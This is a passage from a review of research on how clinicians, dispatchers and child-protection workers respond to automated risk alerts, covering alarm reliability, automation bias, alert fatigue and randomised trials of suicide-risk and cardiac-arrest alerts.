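(1 − p) ÷ p × (cost of a needless action ÷ cost of a miss)

Here p is the share of alerts that are true. If both errors are equally bad, the factor is 1 when half the alerts are true and 99 when 1% are. A searcher who sees few targets and becomes reluctant to report one is therefore behaving sensibly in a game where either error loses one point. In a crisis service, a missed case does far more harm than a needless phone call. A reviewer who sets the criterion by the rarity of true cases, without allowing for that difference in harm, will act too seldom.

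The remedy depends on why reviewers miss true alerts. If their criterion for acting has drifted, managers can explain how little harm a needless call does, report back what happened to patients, or plant test cases so that true alerts seem less rare. These steps won't help reviewers who cannot tell true alerts from false ones, who need more information, more time for each alert, or a rest. Pressing them to act more readily would only add false alarms. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the tendency to miss rare targets, including paired searchers and enforced slower responses. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only a burst of frequent targets with feedback raised detection, and it also raised false alarms, as a looser criterion would.

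Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether a stricter criterion or poorer discrimination explains the vigilance decrement, and Klein and Feltmate describe several reversals in the argument. Reviews in the 1970s found that people reliably adopted a stricter criterion during a watch, while discrimination declined only in some tasks, mainly those that presented a new item at least every 2.5 seconds and required comparison with a remembered standard. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that discrimination declined in a much wider range of tasks, with an average effect size of 0.71.

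Thomson and colleagues later argued that such results could be an artefact. In an easy task people already make almost no false alarms, so a stricter criterion lowers only the hit rate, and the formula then gives a lower score for discrimination. To test this, they asked people to spot words for four-legged creatures and included some words for other animals, which prompted false alarms. Responses to these two kinds of word showed that the criterion had become stricter but discrimination had not declined. Other researchers dispute the method. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact exists but reject the conclusion that discrimination never declines. They also describe a reanalysis of one large study in which the apparent loss of discrimination turned out to be lapses, moments when people failed to respond at all.

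Alerts arrive far more slowly than events did in the experiments where people's ability to tell signals from non-signals declined most clearly. Even the busy team in the staffing example received only 15 alerts an hour. Reviewers therefore seem more likely to require stronger evidence before responding, or to have lapses of attention, than to lose the ability to tell real risks from false alarms, though this extrapolates from experiments with flashes and tones to reviews of patient records.

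### When most alarms are false

The cry-wolf effect is a drop in people's response to alarms after many false ones. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, studied it in 138 undergraduates who worked on a demanding computer task while alarms went off. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% answered either all the alarms or none.

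Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell which alarms are true. If 25% are true, answering a random quarter of them gives the right decision 62.5% of the time, while ignoring them all gives it 75% of the time. But ignoring them all means missing every real event, and people may be reluctant to do that even if it makes them right more often.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, replicated this result only in part. In four experiments, 256 participants operated a simulated chemical plant with an alarm for faulty containers. The alarm caught 80% of faults and went off for 40% of fault-free containers. The researchers varied how common faults were, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true, depending on the group.

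In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. The average response rate rose with reliability, much as Bliss and colleagues had found, but individuals varied widely. Of the 35 participants for whom half the alarms or fewer were true, 16 ignored at least 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically all. Similarly, when a clinic team follows up half its alerts, some staff may be answering all of them and others none.

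In the later experiments, participants could check an alarm against reliable data before deciding. The table shows the results for the groups in which only 10% of alarms were true.

| Experiment | Participants in all five groups | Chance to check | Response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | None | Answered about 16% of alarms by the second block |
| 2 | 80 | About 8 seconds per check | Checked most alarms; nobody ignored 90% or more |
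| 3 | 60 | About 14 seconds per check | Checked most alarms; one person ignored over 80% |
| 4 | 60 | As in experiment 2, with an extra task to do | Ignored most alarms; 3 of 12 people ignored over 90% |

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when people could check the alarms, even though nine checks in ten found nothing wrong. Nearly doubling the length of a check made little difference. Adding a third task brought the effect back, although participants for whom 30% of alarms were true still checked most of them. The results suggest that a service can tolerate many false alerts if reviewers can see the information behind each one and have little else to do. The weak point of the comparison is that a check took seconds in the laboratory, whereas the Kaiser calculation allowed 15 minutes.

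Participants also had to decide whether to check a green light, which meant that the system had found no fault. In the second experiment, when 7% of green lights were wrong, participants checked about 40% of all green lights, but only about 9% when they had an extra task. Even when 28% of green lights were wrong, participants with the extra task checked only about 30%. When a suicide-risk model raises no alert, it is right far more often than those green lights were, because most patients never attempt suicide. Daily experience therefore gives busy staff little reason to check patients the model has not flagged.

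### Acting on wrong advice, and missing what the software misses

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong alert despite evidence against it. Researchers first documented both with older automation, in settings such as aviation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the bias persists with newer AI tools. The report describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels that they believed an AI system had suggested. Participants corrected fewer wrong labels when corrections took extra effort, and those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

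Incorrect automated advice can also mislead clinicians. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms, with a suggested rating from an AI system that was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports the results. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they also include the benefit of correct ones. The same paper cites an older study in which incorrect output from detection software led readers to miss cancers they had identified without it.

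Bad advice may still mislead people when an explanation appears beside it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Jabbour and colleagues found in 2023 that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

A newer experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found a smaller effect. Pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments with advice, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. The error rate must have been higher among experts who received bad advice, because the 560 assessments include cases in which the advice was right or the expert already agreed with it. Time pressure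 did not change how often experts gave up a right answer, but it seemed to make their estimates worse when they did. The finding about time pressure is tentative because the team had to discard too much data for a formal test.

Clinicians can still do better with AI than without it. *AI Consilium* also summarises 2026 meta-analyses in which clinicians with a language model outperformed those without one on several diagnostic measures, though results varied widely and publication bias remained a concern. In a 2025 trial, doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. A service with a tight response-time target might not allow them that extra time.

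Researchers disagree about how large automation bias is among professionals. A review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (July 2025), counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether an offender would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker in studies of experts doing their own kind of work, including all four that did not find the bias. However, Dratsch's radiologists were also doing their own kind of work and were badly misled. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong suggestions was about 37 percentage points for very experienced readers, compared with 60 for inexperienced ones, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

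More accurate software may make errors harder for reviewers to catch. If a classifier is wrong in one alert out of fifty, the reviewer has to spot that error after dozens of correct alerts in a row.

### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

The child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers an unplanned test with real decisions. Call workers there decide whether to "screen in" each report of possible abuse or neglect, which means sending it for investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which summarises hundreds of administrative records in a score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to turn the report down.

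The county later discovered a fault. Database queries had been returning zeros for some facts about families, so workers had seen scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the ones the model should have produced. They used 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, spanning the tool's introduction and excluding reports the county was legally required to investigate.

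Workers paid attention to the tool. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but the rate for cases that warranted the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. They did not follow the tool blindly. They screened in 66% of all cases where the tool displayed the mandatory label, and 57% of those where it displayed the label by mistake.

Workers did much better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Cases whose true score warranted the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The results of the investigations supported these choices. Among screened-in cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county went on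 to offer services in more than half of those with an underestimated score and in 15% of the others.

Workers largely avoided errors of omission but made many errors of commission, if every investigation after a mistaken label counts as an error. Some may not have been errors, because the "true" score was only the model's own estimate and a worker could have had other reasons to investigate. It is also unclear whether workers noticed anything wrong with the scores. They could have formed a view from the call and the records and given the score modest weight, which would produce much the same pattern.

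De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the good results. Workers could hear the allegation and open the original records, which still held the correct values for the data that the tool had read as zeros. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and newer recruits might rely on it more. The tool displayed only a score, without the data behind it. Seeing those data might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers that they did not need to open the records.

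### Racial disparities, and the reasons for overrides

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied whether workers' overrides at the same hotline made decisions fairer. In *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, they compared actual decisions with a hypothetical rule that would investigate every child the tool rated as high-risk. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool screened in 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of white children for investigation, a gap of 7.1 points.

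The gap in percentage points could be larger under the hypothetical rule simply because the rule would have investigated more children of both groups. But the ratio between the groups would also have been higher under the rule, at 1.36 compared with 1.16 for workers using the tool. Before the tool arrived, workers had screened in 50.5% of Black children and 42.7% of white children, a gap of 7.8 points. Workers using the tool therefore kept the disparity close to its earlier level, below what the tool alone would have created.

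Stapleton and colleagues first found that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and workers using the tool for 46.5%. After the county sent corrected data, the order reversed, with 48.4% for the tool alone and 50.4% for workers using it. The researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also doubt that workers' decisions should be judged against the tool's predictions. Their qualitative research found that workers did not agree with what the tool was designed to predict or how success was measured. The tool estimates the chance of events such as a child's later removal from home. The researchers note that a worker's decision also depends on other things, including what the caller has just said, whether the family was investigated recently, and what the agency has the staff to do. A worker who overrides the tool may therefore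 be judging something other than the risk it estimates, and a count of overrides cannot show how often that happens.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided the problem of comparing predictions by measuring what happened to children. In a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in another American county, teams of about five social workers could consult a similar score for some reported families but not for others. They consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose teams could consult the score, although the teams did not investigate more families overall or more children with high scores. Grimon and Mills conclude from the teams' notes that the score freed workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The gains came mostly from complicated cases.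 These teams usually met on the next weekday morning and talked each case through, so the trial provides little evidence about a lone reviewer at night.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues that governments are wrong to rely on human oversight as a safeguard for algorithms. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require such oversight of government algorithms and found that people often cannot provide it, partly because of automation bias. A nominal human check therefore makes a faulty system look acceptable and lets the vendor and the agency avoid responsibility when the system does harm. Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify the algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public should then review and approve the plan.

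The hotline findings count against a strong version of the first claim. Allegheny's workers coped with many wrong scores, and the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial made better decisions with an algorithm than without one. But these workers had independent information and permission to disagree. Green's more recent examples lack these conditions. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying, about appeals against automated account bans, that overseers are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. Manzey's students also stopped checking alarms when they had too much else to do.

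The Allegheny evidence gives some support to the second claim. Workers made sensible decisions in individual cases, but De-Arteaga and colleagues' discussion implies that the workers did not recognise the fault behind the wrong scores. Reviewers see one case at a time, while a faulty database query is easiest to spot across thousands, so somebody has to be responsible for checking the whole system, however good the individual reviews are. Green's demand for evidence is also reasonable. Grimon and Mills showed in a trial that their combination of people and software worked, and a mental-health service could test its own arrangement in the same way.

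### How far students and hotline workers resemble crisis staff

Students in a simulated plant lose only a little money when they ignore a true alarm. Crisis staff have much stronger reasons to check, because a missed alert can be followed by a death and an inquest, so the percentages from these experiments should not go into a staffing plan. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over, especially for rare targets and wrong advice, where researchers have seen the same effects in professionals. Strong motives do not prevent every miss, since Mackworth's research began with operators who missed submarines despite having every reason to find them.

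Child-protection workers are a closer match. They are trained and work from incomplete accounts, and a wrong decision can lead to a death. But they usually work at a slower pace than crisis-line staff. Emergency dispatchers, such as those in a randomised trial in Copenhagen, work at a more similar pace. The child-protection hotline workers also screened in almost half their reports, so they were not searching for one serious case among many false alerts. Their risk scores appeared beside every report without interrupting them, so the hotline studies cannot show how staff react after being interrupted by many alerts in a week.

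The largest difference is that a mental-health reviewer who receives only alerts never sees the cases the software misses, and so cannot correct those errors. In Allegheny, every report reached a worker whatever its score, so workers could identify children whose scores were too low, and they handled this type of error best.

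## Randomised trials of alerts shown to clinicians and emergency dispatchers

In a randomised trial, chance determines when staff see an alert, so a clear difference in what they do next is probably due to the alert. Manzey's experiments were randomised but did not involve patients. The Allegheny studies involved real families, without randomisation. Two randomised trials have tested suicide-risk alerts with real patients, but in general medical clinics rather than mental-health services. Two more trials took place in emergency dispatch centres, where the time pressure is closer to that of a crisis line.

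### A pop-up and an icon in Vanderbilt's neurology clinics

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared interruptive alerts with passive icons in three neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. An interruptive alert stops the user's work until they respond, while a passive icon can go unnoticed. Some neurology patients, such as people with Huntington's disease, have a raised risk of suicide, but not all of these clinics routinely screened for it.

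When a patient checked in, a model used diagnoses, medication, past visits and demographic details to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or more, the record system randomly assigned the visit to one of two displays. One opened a window on the clinician's screen and showed an icon in the patient's summary panel. The other showed only the icon, with the words "elevated suicide risk score", and the clinician could open the same window by hovering over it. From that window, the clinician could choose to assess the patient with the C-SSRS or in another way.

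Between August 2022 and February 2023 the model flagged 596 of 7,732 visits, or 8%. The flagged visits involved 561 patients and 71 clinicians, from senior doctors to genetic counsellors. Walsh and colleagues also read the notes of similar patients seen at the same clinics a year earlier, before the alerts existed.

| | Pop-up and icon | Icon only | Year before, no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged or similar visits | 289 | 307 | 832 |
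| Clinician decided to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) | – |
| Assessment written in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) | 64 (8%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinicians, the pop-up made the odds of a decision to screen about 18 times higher (95% interval 6 to 49). Still, 168 of the 289 pop-ups (58%) led to no decision to screen.

Clinicians probably completed between 63 and 121 screenings after a pop-up. In the 58 decisions to screen that had no written assessment, the clinician may have asked the questions without writing anything down, or may have clicked the option without screening. With the icon, 11 of the 12 decisions led to a written assessment, presumably because only clinicians who meant to screen would look for the window.

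There is little evidence on why clinicians dismissed the pop-ups. They used the window's comment box in 40 visits across both groups. Most of these comments (32) recorded whether the clinician had screened the patient and whether the result was negative. In four, clinicians wrote that the alert was inappropriate for the patient, and in two, that they had put off the screening. Clinicians may have dismissed some of the 168 pop-ups for good reasons and others because the clinic was running late, but there are too few comments to tell.

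Walsh and colleagues did not measure alert fatigue either, and Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI tested for alerting clinicians of suicide risk at three VUMC clinics* (2025) leaves the question to future studies. The trial would have been a poor test of alert fatigue because its 71 clinicians shared 289 pop-ups over six months, or about four each, whereas the lowest threshold in the Kaiser Permanente calculation produced 162 alerts every weekday.

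When only the icon appeared, clinicians documented an assessment in 4% of visits, half the rate of the year before and a fall that chance would not easily explain. Walsh and colleagues mention this fall as a sign that clinicians were not simply screening more because they knew they were in a trial. But the same clinicians saw both displays, and some may have started to wait for the pop-up and ask fewer questions when none appeared, which would be an error of omission caused by the alert system. Across both groups, clinicians documented an assessment in 12% of flagged visits, so the overall gain on the previous year was about 5 percentage points, compared with 14 points for the pop-up group alone. Changes in the mix of patients or staff between the two years could also have affected these comparisons.

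These results don't show that the alerts prevented harm, because the main outcome was a decision to screen. In the 30 days after the visits, Vanderbilt's records showed no suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts, psychiatric admissions or related emergency visits in either group. Walsh and colleagues note that the trial was too small to detect a change in suicide attempts.

The absence of any recorded event also raises doubt about the model. The average predicted risk was a little over 3%, so if the predictions were accurate, a suicide attempt would have followed about 20 of the 596 visits. In an earlier test in which the model scored patients but sent no alerts, one in 23 of those it flagged later reported suicidal thoughts, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Vanderbilt's records may have missed some attempts treated at other hospitals. Still, the lack of any recorded attempts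 when about 20 were predicted suggests that the scores were too high for neurology patients, and clinicians who dismissed the pop-ups may often have been right.

### A printed prompt at HealthPartners

HealthPartners, a health system based in Minnesota, tested a printed prompt for clinicians in 15 primary-care clinics between July 2021 and July 2022. *Randomized pilot of a clinical decision support tool to increase suicide screening* (2024) covers 115 patients with a raised estimated suicide risk who had, or were at risk of, opioid use disorder or overdose. An alert in the record system prompted the staff who show patients to their rooms to print a handout for the clinician. In every clinic, the handout suggested discussing opioid risks. In clinics randomly assigned to the intervention, it also warned of the suicide risk and recommended screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating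 Scale (C-SSRS).

Clinicians completed a Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) within 14 days for 20.3% of the 69 patients in the intervention clinics and 17.4% of the 46 in the other clinics, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.70). Between 71% and 75% of the completed assessments scored 0, meaning no risk.

The HealthPartners pilot was too small to show that the prompt was useless. By a rough calculation, its data are compatible with anything from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 17, and allowing for the grouping of patients by clinic would widen that range. The top of the range is close to the 18-point difference in written assessments between Vanderbilt's two displays. But the result also fits the Vanderbilt finding that a prompt nobody had to answer did little. The HealthPartners prompt also appeared on the same sheet of paper as advice about another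 problem.

### Cardiac-arrest alerts in Copenhagen

A neurologist can put off a conversation about suicide until the next appointment, but an emergency dispatcher has to act during the call. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested an alert at Copenhagen's emergency medical service on calls from September 2018 to December 2019, in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. When someone's heart has stopped, the dispatcher has to recognise this from the caller's description, send help, and talk the caller through chest compressions.

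A speech-recognition model analysed each call and updated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. Once the probability passed a threshold, the software randomly showed the dispatcher an alert or withheld it. The dispatchers, who were nurses and paramedics, could ignore the alert, but if they followed it, they were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor at once.

The model caught more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, but it also raised more false alarms. This comparison covers all 169,049 calls that the model processed, including 1,110 confirmed arrests.

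| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

Blomberg and colleagues randomised 5,242 flagged calls, and the software showed dispatchers an alert in 2,581 of them. They excluded 4,588 calls, leaving 654 confirmed cardiac arrests for analysis. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) with an alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without one, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .15).

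Dispatchers were no faster at recognising an arrest with the alerts either, taking an average of 1.7 minutes in both groups. They recognised it about 20 seconds after an alert appeared, compared with about 22 seconds after a withheld alert would have appeared. They gave instructions for chest compressions in 64.8% of calls with an alert and 61.9% of calls without one, a difference that could also be due to chance.

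### Why the alerts made so little difference

Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and say they should have given dispatchers more training. Dispatchers may have distrusted the alerts, since more than four in five were false and people discount unreliable alarms. The number of alerts is a less likely cause, because the whole dispatch centre saw only about five a day.

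The philosopher Elisabeth Hildt discusses several possible reasons for the dispatchers' behaviour in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). They include poor communication and training when the service introduced the tool, false alerts, and the lack of any explanation of why an alert had appeared. But she notes that no study has investigated the dispatchers' actual reasons, so the case for adding explanations is still speculative.

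Another possibility is that dispatchers had little room to improve. The analysis included only arrests that the model had flagged, which seem to have been easier to recognise. Without an alert, dispatchers recognised 90.5% of them, compared with 77.5% of all arrests. Perfect use of the alerts could therefore have raised recognition by only 9.5 percentage points, but Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10. The trial also included 654 calls instead of the planned 712. A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from 2 points worse to 7 points better, so a modest benefit is quite possible.

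Dispatchers who already recognise about 90% of cardiac arrests can still improve. *Swedish dispatchers' compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* cites work by Hardeland and colleagues in which teaching, simulated calls and feedback raised recognition from 89% to 95% and cut late recognition from 21% to 6%. A ceiling on recognition also can't explain why the alerts saved no time, because the model flagged arrests an average of about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised them.

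Blomberg and colleagues excluded 4,588 calls after randomisation. Of these, 4,283 were false alerts and 305 were real cardiac arrests excluded under rules set in advance, for example because somebody had already started chest compressions before the call. Excluding the false alerts probably did little to distort the recognition rates, because a message on a dispatcher's screen has no effect on whether the patient's heart has already stopped. However, dispatchers saw 2,122 false alerts, and the comparison leaves out how these affected the handling of those calls. In signal detection terms, the trial compares hits but not false alarms, so it cannot show whether alerts made dispatchers better at telling arrests from other calls or just readier to suspect an arrest.

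Blomberg and colleagues estimated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances as part of a full cardiac-arrest response, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That would have raised the number of emergency ambulance dispatches by 2.7%. The number of extra ambulances is lower than a positive predictive value of 17.8% might suggest, because about two-thirds of the falsely flagged calls had received the full response anyway. This looks like a reasonable trade for an ambulance service if the extra ambulances are available, but a mental-health team with one clinician on duty could not handle 28 extra responses so easily.

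The way the alert was displayed may also have affected the result. The Copenhagen alert was conspicuous but did not otherwise interfere with the dispatcher's work, so it was more like Vanderbilt's icon than its pop-up. An alert that required a response might have had more effect, but it might also have distracted a dispatcher who was already questioning a frightened caller.

### Later studies of emergency calls

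By the end of 2024, *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2024), a review of the research, had found only one randomised trial on helping call-takers recognise a cardiac arrest, the Copenhagen trial. A Swedish trial has since tested software for a different decision in the dispatch room, with somewhat better results.

Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied dispatch decisions made when at least two low-priority patients were waiting and only one ambulance was free. The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button. In half the cases, chosen at random, the software then marked the patient with the highest risk score and used a colour to show the level of confidence. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls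 and sent the ambulance. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient later found to have the worst vital signs, or tied for the worst.

Across 1,245 such situations between 2021 and 2024, dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the software and 62.5% without it. Random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time. The result only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.047), and Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing data can move it to either side of the significance threshold. They had planned for 1,500 situations but stopped early so that the study could go into a doctoral thesis.

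Unlike the dispatchers in Copenhagen, these dispatchers mostly followed the software. They sent the ambulance to the patient with the highest score in 80.9% of cases when they could see the scores, compared with 54.0% when they could not. Some may have tried to get around the randomisation to see the scores. The researchers discarded 350 comparisons because dispatchers ran another one before sending an ambulance. Of these, 200 were in the group without scores, more than chance would predict.

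Two differences could explain the better reception. The Swedish dispatchers asked for the advice when they had a choice to make, while in Copenhagen it appeared uninvited in the middle of a call. Bad advice also did less harm in Sweden, because the ambulance still went to a patient who needed one. The nearest equivalent in a mental-health service would be software that ranks people already waiting for a call. If the Swedish result carries over, staff may accept such a ranking more readily than separate alarms, although the ranking has to be right, as Open Up's chatbot shows.

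Dispatchers followed the software's advice about as often when it showed low confidence (80.3% of cases) as when it showed high confidence (81.7%), although the high-confidence advice was right much more often (78.5% against 67.4%). They seem to have paid little attention to the colour that indicated confidence. When they overruled the software, they tended to make the result worse. Spangler and colleagues estimate that dispatchers would have been right 72.2% of the time if they had always followed it. This estimate judges dispatchers by vital signs alone, and a dispatch nurse may have had other reasons to send help to someone first.

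The software also seems to have sped up the decision. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the scores and 202 seconds without them. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. Accuracy rose slightly, so the faster decisions were not obviously worse.

The Swedish trial also comes closest to measuring fatigue, because it followed staff for almost four years. The odds that a dispatcher would follow the advice fell by an estimated 2% a month, though the interval around that estimate just includes no change. Spangler and colleagues read this as no evidence of a decline. That is statistically fair, but a 2% monthly fall would more than halve the odds over the whole study, so a slow loss of trust or attention remains possible.

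Other recent studies have tested models on past emergency calls, without showing alerts to dispatchers. In Copenhagen, Wenstrup, Havtorn and colleagues (2023) built a model that detects strokes, described in *A retrospective study on machine learning-assisted stroke recognition for medical helpline calls*. A later review, *Methods for improving the identification of acute stroke during ambulance calls*, reports that the model raised sensitivity from 52.7% to 63.0% and positive predictive value from 17.1% to 24.9%.

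A newer Norwegian model combines the words of the call with the patient's medical history. In *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls*, Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues (2026) report a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 79.6%. The model detected 9 of 14 strokes that the call centre had missed. Strokes made up 23% of the test calls, but the centre in Bergen takes about 56,000 emergency calls a year, of which only about 415 concern strokes that no doctor has yet assessed. At that rate, the model would raise more than 11,000 alerts a year, and only about 3% would be correct. Iversen and colleagues have not yet chosen a threshold for live use, and a higher one would reduce the number of alerts. Their data exclude psychiatric calls, on the advice of an ethics committee.

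The question raised by the Copenhagen trial therefore remains open, even with better models. A stroke or cardiac-arrest model can outperform a call centre on recordings and still make no difference when a dispatcher has to decide whether to believe its alert.

### A suicide-risk flag in three US health systems

The trial most relevant to mental-health services has not yet published results. Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial*, describe a test of Simon and colleagues' record-scoring model in more than 50 mental-health clinics at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, Henry Ford Health and HealthPartners. In a stepped-wedge trial, every clinic eventually receives the new system, in random order. The researchers can compare each clinic with its own earlier results and with clinics that are still waiting.

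The flag is meant to catch patients whom a questionnaire misses, some of whom may be hiding suicidal thoughts or may not see themselves as at risk. Normally, the process may stop if a patient skips the PHQ-9 or answers item 9 negatively. If the model has flagged the patient, the clinician should go on to the C-SSRS as if the answer had been positive. The clinician decides what happens after the assessment, which matters because patients and staff had worried that a risk score might lead to coercive treatment.

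Unlike the Vanderbilt trial, this one measures harm. Its main outcome is the rate of fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts within 90 and 180 days of a visit. The researchers expect to include about 395,000 patients and expect the model to flag 4% to 5% of them. *Effectiveness of Integrating Suicide Care in Primary Care* (2024) used a similar design to evaluate a whole suicide-care programme. It examined suicide attempts at 19 practices in Washington State, which began the programme on randomly assigned dates.

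The new trial is large but could still miss a worthwhile benefit. Stumbo and colleagues expect an attempt rate of 0.6% and calculate that they can reliably detect a difference of 1.5 percentage points. A rate of 0.6% cannot fall by 1.5 points, so the calculation makes sense only for flagged patients, whose rate is much higher. If their rate is near the 6.4% in the Kaiser Permanente calculation, a 1.5-point drop would mean preventing almost a quarter of their attempts, which would be a large effect for a flag that only prompts an assessment.

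No results from the trial appear to have been published. Decentrialz's copy of the registry entry, *Implementation of Suicide Risk Models in Health Systems*, gives a planned end date of 1 January 2026. Tundra Space's copy, which has the same title, still lists the trial as enrolling by invitation.

The pending results should show whether adding a flag reduces suicide attempts, but will provide less information about reviewers' workload. The trial randomises when each clinic gets the flag, but not how many flags each clinician receives. The researchers survey clinicians before the launch and six months after it, asking whether the flag is useful, acceptable and easy to use. Each health system decides how to introduce the model.

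None of these trials randomly varied the threshold or the number of alerts per reviewer in a mental-health service, or compared different acknowledgement deadlines. A service with a working alert system could do so fairly cheaply, for example by randomly assigning some weeks to a higher threshold, or some teams to a ten-minute deadline and others to thirty minutes. It would need to count patient contacts and the planted cases that reviewers catch, as well as acknowledgements.

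## Alert records from hospitals and community mental-health teams

Most of the evidence on alert load comes from the records of systems in routine use, which cover far more alerts than any trial. But clinicians who get many alerts may differ in other ways from those who get few.

### A million reminders in primary care

Ancker and colleagues used 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug warnings from clinics around New York to test whether overload or desensitisation better explains alert fatigue. The median clinician received about 4,200 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings. That rate could hardly fall further, so the reminders are the better test.

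The team calculated an acceptance rate for each clinician. The table splits clinicians at the median of four measures that could indicate overload.

| Measure | Acceptance by clinicians above the median | Acceptance by clinicians below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient | 17.0% | 25.4% |
| Patients' burden of illness | 18.9% | 23.5% |
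| Patients seen per year | 20.7% | 21.7% |

The first two differences held up after statistical adjustment, the third narrowly did not, and the fourth was indistinguishable from chance even before adjustment. Only one of the six new reminders, a flu-vaccine reminder for older patients, showed the early peak and decline in acceptance that desensitisation would produce. Ancker and colleagues suspect that acceptance fell because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

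The result for repeated reminders is harder to assign to one explanation. Ancker and colleagues count it as overload, reasoning that a repeated reminder rarely contains new information, but it could also be desensitisation, which means responding less to something already seen.

Ignoring reminders, for whatever reason, could also make a clinician see more of them per visit, because a reminder about an overdue vaccine will usually come back until somebody gives the vaccine. The records fit this explanation. When clinicians overrode the first reminder for a patient, they overrode 88% of the later ones that year, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first. Some of those clinicians were surely right each time, for example because the patient had refused, but with over a million alerts the team could not check which overrides were appropriate.

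Clinicians were unexpectedly almost twice as likely to accept reminders for each additional drug warning per visit, the opposite of what the overload theory predicts. Ancker and colleagues think an unmeasured feature of the patients, such as taking many medicines, may explain this. An unmeasured feature could equally explain part of the results that do fit the theory, so such comparisons can be misleading. Ancker and colleagues also cite an influential review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

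### Alarms from wearable monitors

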